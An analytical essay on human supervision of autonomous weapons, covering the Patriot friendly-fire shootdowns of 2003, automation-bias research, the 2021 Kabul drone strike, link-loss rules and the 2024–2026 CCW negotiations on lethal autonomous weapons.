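The default action of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

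During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait hit a British Tornado (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could remain in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Some time later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and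 the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because it thought he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, since the system had identified the target as a missile. The evidence may have existed somewhere in the system, but the abort command could save the pilot only if somebody recognised it while the interceptor was flying. The crew's displays and training gave them little reason to doubt the track.

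The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the wider causes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With some 60 batteries deployed, the board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft possibly millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead to a shootdown. If every battery had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two shootdowns would be less than one error per million. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

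The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to the rest of the air-defence network, sometimes including their own battalion headquarters. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times that if the Patriot couldn't distinguish aircraft from missiles, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

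Hawley is less hopeful about giving operators more control, because he thinks people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in at the right moment. For about 20 years, he writes, American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term that nobody clearly defined and that in practice could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, although more automation often requires more expertise. It changed the training after 2003, but similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

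Hawley had warned about these problems in 1992, so he has some interest in presenting the shootdowns as predictable. But the Defense Science Board independently criticised the automatic procedure and the crews' training to trust it. Hawley also doesn't want people to approve every shot, because he expects closely involved operators to be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles attack at once. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force forbade Patriots to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would have prevented further mistakes of this kind, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for permission.

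A more recent case suggests such errors can still happen. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Attention and trust

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied the boredom since the Second World War. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move in small regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent after that. The supervisor of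 a munition that searches for two hours has to keep the same kind of watch, and may have to respond only once.

A reliable machine can make people less attentive. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students did simulated flight tasks with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the instruments, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

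At these rates, adding a detector can increase the number of civilians missed. Suppose a supervisor working alone would miss 3 per cent of civilians. The army adds a detector that catches 90 per cent of them, and the supervisor responds to every alarm. If the supervisor kept looking as carefully as before, the two together would miss 0.3 per cent. But if the supervisor now notices only 59 per cent of the people the detector misses, the two will miss 4.1 per cent, which is worse than the supervisor alone. The students' instruments were much easier to read than drone video, so a real supervisor would miss far more than 3 per cent without help. The detector would probably still be worth having, but it would help less than its test results suggest.

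Experience may reduce this bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. That fits Hawley's complaint about short training courses, although the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers in combat.

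Hawley also describes a delay when operators who have only been monitoring have to take control. They are slower to notice that something is wrong, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can choose an action. This delay would add to both the 4 seconds budgeted for noticing and the 5 seconds budgeted for judging. Each extra second adds 14 metres to the radius that the supervisor must watch for cars.

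### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

People supervised the American drone strike in Kabul far more closely than they would supervise most autonomous weapons. The military used as many as six Reaper drones to watch a compound that morning, then followed a white Toyota from it for eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

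U.S. Central Command (2021) reported that the car arrived at the last compound at 4:51 p.m. and the explosion occurred at 4:53. The strike team fired then because the car was stationary, which they thought would reduce the danger to civilians. But the car had stopped because Ahmadi was home, and relatives later said that children had run out to greet him. The team reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it.

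The video gives a more precise sequence. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, describe footage that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit:

| Time before the explosion | What the video shows |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes 30 seconds | The car backs in; a blurry shorter figure stands next to a taller one |
| About 70 seconds | A laser range finder appears briefly |
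| About 30 seconds | The range finder returns and stays on |
| About 21 seconds | One drone's picture shudders, possibly because it has launched the missile |
| Just before | Somebody opens the car's passenger door |

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that a child was visible two minutes before launch but nobody saw the child in real time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10*. This is consistent with the newspaper's figure of two and a half minutes, which was counted back from the explosion instead of the launch. His finding also means that RAND's explanation that the children were outside the frame can't be true of all of them.

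The CIA's warning came much later. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, cites three sources who said that just after the launch, seconds before impact, the agency reported that civilians were present, possibly including children in the car. According to Common Dreams, the New York Times later confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children moments before impact. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the military fired despite a CIA warning, though it does show that the military's own cameras had recorded a child in time to stop the strike.

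ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle in Kabul* reports that operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, but Central Command's times allow less than three minutes between the car's arrival and the explosion. The video fits the shorter interval better. People were moving in the courtyard before the car had finished backing in, which may explain part of the difference.

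On any of these timings, the child was visible long enough for a supervisor to act. Two and a half minutes is almost nine times the 17 seconds in the time budget, and for most of that time the missile hadn't left the drone. The abort command was fast enough, but the crew first had to notice the child, and NZ Herald quotes Said as insisting that the child was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it". The overhead view hid people's heights, the clearer of the two videos had a poor angle into the courtyard, and the team had spent the day interpreting ordinary actions as preparations for an attack.

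The CIA's warning, by contrast, came when little time was left. If the missile flew for 21 seconds and the crew needed 17, they could have acted only on something that became visible in the first 4 seconds. The CIA's observer also had to pass the warning to another organisation, and Lillis and colleagues report that it was unclear whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it was about to fire. Even if the crew had heard the warning in time, they would have had to find somewhere in a crowded neighbourhood to divert the missile.

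The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributed the mistaken Kabul strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law. It recommended reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the inspector general, Sami Said, also warned against generalising from a "very unique" case, then raises broader doubts about the drone programme. The threat of another airport bombing did put the team under unusual pressure, but a supervisor anywhere who has activated a weapon against a supposed enemy will often expect to see enemies.

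### When the link fails

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that autonomous weapons appeal to armies partly because they can work without communications. A supervisor, however, needs a communications link to stop a strike. When jamming, terrain or a damaged antenna cuts that link, the weapon has to follow a rule that somebody chose before launch.

Before an autonomous weapon can respond to the loss of its link with the supervisor, it must detect that loss. If the supervisor sends a signal only to stop a strike, silence could mean either that the supervisor sees no reason to stop it or that the enemy has blocked the order. A regular signal from the supervisor removes this ambiguity. If the weapon expects one every second and treats three missed signals as a lost link, it will detect the loss within about three seconds, but it may pass the last point at which it can abort during that time.

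Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a weapon makes 10,000 engagements and civilians are present in 2 per cent of them. A supervisor with a working link stops 80 per cent of the strikes that would hit civilians, and the link fails at random in 30 per cent of engagements.

| Rule when the link fails | Strikes with civilians present | Attacks given up because of a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 88 | 0 |
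| Stop | 28 | 3,000 |

Stopping prevents 60 strikes on civilians, but the army also gives up 2,940 attacks that would have endangered no civilians, or 49 lost targets for each strike prevented. A commander who accepts this trade-off thinks that a strike on civilians is at least 49 times as bad as losing a target. By the same reasoning, that commander shouldn't launch the weapon unsupervised, because the odds against an unsupervised attack hitting civilians are also 49 to 1.

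Whether a weapon should continue after losing its link to the supervisor depends on why the launch was acceptable. It can reasonably continue if the planners would have launched it without a supervisor, for example over empty sea, but it should stop if they approved the launch only because somebody would be watching. A weapon could also follow different rules in different places, continuing over a military airfield and breaking off near a road. The rules could also change over time, because the planners' knowledge of the area gets older while the link is down.

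Enemies choose when and where to jam. If they learn that the weapon stops when it loses contact, a jammer becomes a cheap defence against the whole fleet. If the weapon continues, jamming no longer protects the target, but it cuts off the only person who could have stopped the strike to spare civilians nearby. Armies therefore have a strong military reason to let the weapon continue, especially against opponents who jam well. Stronger links and short-range relays help, but a radio in a small munition may have to compete with a much more powerful jammer on a lorry.

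Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a ship's gun loses contact with its console and shuts down while a missile is approaching.

### One person and many weapons

Armies would like one person to supervise several weapons, since this requires fewer staff and an operator with only one weapon has little to do during a long search. Cummings and Guerlain tested a similar job in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on several measures and understood the situation less well. The missiles were highly autonomous, but the participants didn't have to search video for civilians, so 12 cannot be taken as a safe number of weapons for an operator who does.

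How many weapons a person can supervise depends mostly on how close together the strikes are. Suppose each weapon strikes once at a random moment in a two-hour search, and the supervisor has to watch the final 30 seconds before each strike. With ten weapons, this takes up 4 per cent of the two hours, and a given strike has about a 7 per cent chance of overlapping with another. With 50 weapons, the chance is 34 per cent. But if ten weapons all find their targets within the same five minutes, as they might when an enemy column appears, the chance is about 84 per cent. The supervisor is then idle for most of the two hours and overloaded for five minutes, which is close to General Vane's description of the Patriot crews.

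Adding supervisors for the busy period would help only if they already knew the situation. Alternatively, the weapons could attack one at a time, each holding off until the supervisor was free. That would suit attacks on parked vehicles but would not work against a salvo of incoming missiles. The ICRC also warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody can predict exactly. A supervisor watching one munition in a swarm might not know which other munition would take over the target if the first broke off.

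The most promising arrangement is for the weapon to hold fire when it detects a possible civilian, then wait for the supervisor's decision. An onboard detector can respond in a second, while a person may need a minute to decide whether the shape beside a lorry is a child. If the weapon circles during that minute, the supervisor no longer has to decide before the last point at which the strike can be aborted. The Patriot's standby launchers were a crude version of this idea, and they failed partly because an order to prepare also allowed the system to fire. A safer design would require a separate command for each strike and give the supervisor a current picture of what the weapon was about to hit.

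Holding first doesn't help when the detector misses someone or when the munition is already too close to turn away. It also takes time and fuel, and the target may drive off. When civilians are rarely present, most holds are unnecessary, so a supervisor who has released the last 20 holds without finding anyone may release the next one without looking.

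## The rules proposed for conditions that change

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Within the general law, each army decides whether its weapons have an automatic hold, a supervisor or a limit on how long they may search. Governments have debated special rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted a "set of elements" for a possible agreement.

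The proposed rules are meant to protect people who arrive after activation by keeping the weapon away from civilians, limiting where and how long it may search, or ensuring that someone can stop it. The ICRC recommends all three together.

### What the ICRC recommends

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. Under its proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, within limits on area, duration and scale, and in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

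In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban on targeting people covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. This phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would outlaw a weapon that strikes anyone who walks up to it but not a munition that strikes radars and kills whoever is standing beside them, so the other restrictions have to protect those people.

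The ICRC would also limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects, such as the requisitioned civilian vehicle discussed earlier, are lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, and can lose that status before the strike. A weapon that may attack only tanks avoids this problem if it recognises tanks reliably. But the limit does not protect civilians who are near a lawful target, such as the passengers of a bus that breaks down next to a tank.

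### Use only where civilians are absent

To follow this rule, a user has to find an area without civilians, or keep civilians out of it, before activating the weapon. If that works, nobody needs to detect a family from the air or stop a strike within seconds. The user needs good evidence about who is in the area and who might enter it, for example from patrols on the roads, a guarded fence or long observation of a stretch of sea.

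The rule's strictness depends on the area it covers. The thinly populated country in the earlier illustration has 0.2 moving people per square kilometre. If a munition may search 100 square kilometres of it, an average of 20 people are walking about in the engagement area, and the chance that it is empty is about two in a billion. But the chance that somebody is within 100 metres of a given target at a given moment is only 0.6 per cent. Requiring civilians to be absent from the whole engagement area would therefore forbid nearly all use on land outside fenced zones, whereas requiring only that they are unlikely to be near a target would call for an estimate of risk, which commanders already have to make.

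An army could formally comply by ordering everyone to leave and treating the district as empty after the deadline. But people who are old, ill or have nowhere to go often stay behind, and they keep their legal protection. The order also puts the people who leave on the roads.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December, contains a much weaker version, under which states should limit the weapon to "a defined perimeter" to make harm to civilians less likely. An army could draw that perimeter around a market town, and a perimeter that is only a set of coordinates in the weapon's software doesn't stop civilians from entering.

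### Limits on area and time

A user's judgement at activation is more likely to remain correct if the weapon can't go far or search for long. The December draft therefore lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, but it sets no figures. Some states found even these general terms too demanding. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the group's final week, records the ICRC defending the measures by pointing out the lack of figures.

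Setting a figure would require knowing how quickly districts change. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any hour that displaced people start to fill a district that was quiet at activation. The chance is then almost 10 per cent over a two-hour search and 1.7 per cent over a 20-minute search. Real rates must vary greatly between a static front and a collapsing one. The American casualty files can't supply them because they cover only strikes after which somebody reported harm.

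Limits on duration also count time from activation, when the planners' information may already be old. A munition that searches for 20 minutes using last night's pictures complies more easily than one that searches for two hours while a drone checks the road every minute. Since an observation of a small area loses most of its value within minutes, a limit on the age of the most recent observation would address the problem more directly. The December draft has no such limit.

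An army could easily comply with these limits in form only. It could write a mission order that covers a whole province for as long as the fuel lasts. It could also launch twelve munitions one after another, each with a two-hour limit, and keep an area under attack for a whole day. If a limit on the number of engagements applies to each weapon separately, fifty munitions with one strike each can still make fifty strikes.

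The United States has a national rule of this kind in Directive 3000.09, the 2012 Pentagon policy described earlier. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 and added a limit on area to the limit on time. If a weapon can't complete its engagements within the timeframe and area its commander and operators intend, it must end them or get an operator's input.

Requiring an engagement to stay within its intended time and area would stop a munition that had drifted beyond its search area or was still circling long after its mission should have finished. But the weapon would stop because it had passed a time limit or boundary, not because civilians had arrived. If the commander intended a two-hour search and families arrive after 70 minutes, the weapon is still within its limits. Other parts of American policy and the law of war may require the commander to react, but this rule doesn't make the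 weapon do so. The commander also sets the timeframe. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without consulting any other government.

### Supervision and deactivation

A rule that requires a human supervisor also has to require that the supervisor have a current picture of the area, a working link to the weapon and enough time to act before the last abort point, as the time budget in the previous section showed. An inspector would want to see trials in which people walked or drove into the danger area at unannounced times, with a record of how often the supervisor stopped the strike.

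The December draft is less specific. In it, the GGE on LAWS asks states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons contain a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them automatically. Because of the "and/or", either measure is enough. A munition without a radio would therefore satisfy the clause if it destroyed itself at the end of its search. In the earlier case of forty people resting beside a radar, that would happen at eight o'clock, 50 minutes after the families had stopped in the lay-by and the munition had turned towards them.

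A self-destruct mechanism protects people who might otherwise find a live warhead in a field the next day, but not those who arrive while the weapon is searching. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation, so a self-destruct timer could run for a week and still meet this clause, although it might conflict with the separate clause on duration.

The choice of "and/or" is practical, because "and" would rule out weapons that can't receive a signal, for instance deep underwater or under heavy jamming, and some of those operate where civilians hardly ever go. States could instead require remote deactivation wherever civilians may enter the danger area, and accept a built-in mechanism alone where civilians can't enter. That would base the exception on the risk to civilians, but it would again depend on users being honest about where civilians may go.

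Remote deactivation can also be a formality. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC points out that some of the measures require only that a user be able to do something, not that the user do it. An army could fit an off switch, assign one operator to fifty munitions and give that operator no view of the targets. The operator could then deactivate the weapons but would rarely know of a reason to do so.

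### No duty to look for civilians

The December draft does not require a weapon to carry a sensor that detects people, to check the danger area before it strikes, or to hold fire if somebody is there. It does require compliance with the general rules on precautions, and it prohibits use if the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A user could satisfy these rules with good planning or a separate drone. In some circumstances, the general duty to take feasible precautions might include a duty to check the area, but lawyers would have to argue this case by case.

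A munition that senses only radar signals could meet all five measures that the draft lists for human judgement and control and still not detect people standing beside the radar antenna. The measures are a responsible chain of command in which a person has assessed the legal questions, limits on the munition's mission, parameters that it can't change significantly by itself, a self-destruct mechanism, and a defined perimeter with military targets.

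A duty to carry a sensor would also be easy to evade. The detectors trained on clear daylight pictures found nobody in simulated low light, so a manufacturer could install one, call the weapon compliant and sell it for use at dusk. The duty would need a performance standard, such as the share of people the detector must find at a given height, in given light, at a place not included in its training data. The closest provision in the draft calls for testing, "including realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, but the draft sets no pass mark and doesn't mention passers-by.

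### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The experts adopted their final report during the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The Chair had proposed stopping the clock so the meeting could finish its work, and the official date is Friday 4 September.

The December draft had "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" compliance with the law. The adopted text reverses the central phrase to "control and human judgement". During the final week, Israel explained that it wanted the change because treating "human judgement and control" as a single concept made it easy to read the phrase as ongoing human control of the weapon. In the new order, "human" directly describes only the judgement, so a timer or a software boundary could more easily count as the control. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece accepted the new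 order because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control. Britain considered human mechanisms only one part of a broader set of controls.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several other changes. The Chair described the result to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript.

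| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |
| Law to comply with | "international law, in particular IHL" | "international law applicable in armed conflict", in the Chair's description |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Design and development | Users and makers must take the rules into account in both | References removed |

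Human Rights Watch says the change in the second row narrows the scope to humanitarian law alone. The Chair's wording seems slightly wider than that, but still narrower than Panama and Bangladesh wanted, since both had argued that human rights law can also apply.

The July draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but none of these words appear in the adopted report. A reliability requirement would have come closest to setting a standard for a people detector or an abort link. In December, the limit on targets covered "military objects", a looser term than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature", and the July draft no longer included that limit. The ICRC asked for a limit to be restored in its own stricter terms. Neither the Chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's list mentions its return.

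Another change concerns which weapons the rules cover. The Chair explained shortly before adoption that the text distinguishes a class of targets, within which the weapon selects what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that people have determined, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, a weapon still falls within the definition if people choose only a class. This implies that it may fall outside the definition if they choose a specific group. The new rules might therefore not apply to a munition sent to attack one named tank company, even though a civilian could walk up to any of the company's tanks while the munition was searching.

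Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Both still consider the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### How governments read the text

Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that, in its understanding, control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the word "must" in the report binds Türkiye only to the extent of its existing obligations. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

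The ICRC partly agrees. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A user might do that by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a short search, without controlling the weapon after activating it. The main disagreement is about whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC regards all of them as a minimum. Canada doesn't regard them as existing obligations or think they must all be applied together, so a state could choose whichever suited the circumstances. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "inter alia" and "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional.

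In its statement, Israel named system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways of exercising judgement without continuous supervision. All of these may be finished before any civilian arrives. The judgement can stay valid if the limits on the mission are tight enough, but then those limits provide all the protection, and the statement included no figures for them either.

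Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It took this to mean constant human control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. That is true of a gun firing at a missile, but much less true of a munition that circles for two hours, which is also far more likely to encounter passing civilians. The proposal also asked only for a capacity to intervene, which the crew of a ship's gun has to some extent whenever it can switch the gun off between attacks.

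Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" when the text refers to a weapon's effects, because the law judges attackers on what they could expect and doesn't require perfect prediction. Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". Either wording would probably excuse a user who had no warning of refugees, but it would leave open how small a foreseen risk has to be before the user may ignore it.

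At the group's March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Directive 3000.09 uses a similar standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many delegations thought the proposed phrase was insufficient to protect civilians. Good faith describes the user's state of mind, so someone can activate a weapon in good faith and still have no means of learning what happens next.

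Russia accepts that human control is important but would let each state decide what form it takes. A state could then count activating the weapon as control.

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the first chance to turn the experts' text into a treaty negotiation. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and a single objection would have been enough to block it because the CCW decides by consensus.

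The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both assessments are accurate, because the mandate goes beyond discussing elements of an instrument, but the same states can block a binding text in 2028.

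Counts of support differ because they measure different things. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument by August. The coalition's count halfway through the conference was 98, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a state can support that resolution and still want the instrument to be voluntary.

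Supporters could avoid the consensus rule by using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of members agree, currently at least 65 states, a negotiating conference follows. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members in favour of negotiations by September, so there may already be enough votes, though supporting negotiations in a meeting is easier than defying the United States and Russia in writing. Any treaty would bind only the states that joined it, as with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

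### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It also expects them to bring large humanitarian benefits. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

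Two arguments support this position. The existing duties to take precautions and to cancel an attack adapt to the circumstances. They require more of a user with clear video and a good link than of one whose frequencies are all jammed, whereas a fixed limit of thirty minutes would treat both alike. A fixed limit could also endanger civilians. If an army is not allowed to let a munition search a wood for an hour to find a rocket launcher, it might shell the whole wood, and no comparable limit would apply to the shells. Rules on autonomous weapons should therefore allow for what the attacker would do instead.

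Flexible duties are hard to enforce, however, because outsiders can rarely check what was feasible. A limit on area and duration is recorded in the mission order and the weapon's settings, so an investigator who obtained them could check it quickly. Existing law also does not settle when an attack begins or how long an earlier assessment remains valid. Austria argues that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A treaty could settle some of this in one sentence, for example by stating that the duty to cancel applies from activation until impact.

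Opponents of new terms such as "human control" often point out that existing treaties don't contain them. Pakistan replied in March that states should ask instead whether a safeguard meets present challenges. This is a good reply for conditions that change during a search, since the drafters of the 1977 Protocol mostly had in mind people who could see their target or knew where it was.

The argument for a treaty is weaker if its contents are weak. A binding protocol that reproduced the December draft would still say that states "should" ensure the measures on control, and allow a self-destruct timer in place of an off switch. A voluntary standard that required a working abort link near roads might protect more people, if armies followed it. The ICRC's proposals would add real obligations, above all the bans and the limit on targets, but those have been the hardest parts to keep in a text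 that every state must accept.

National rules also affect what private contracts mean. Varella reports the alleged wording of an early 2026 agreement between OpenAI, an American AI company, and the US military. Under that wording, the company's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The United States has refused to accept the term "human control" in Geneva, and the standard in Directive 3000.09 is human judgment. If no other law or policy requires human control, the clause may prohibit very little.
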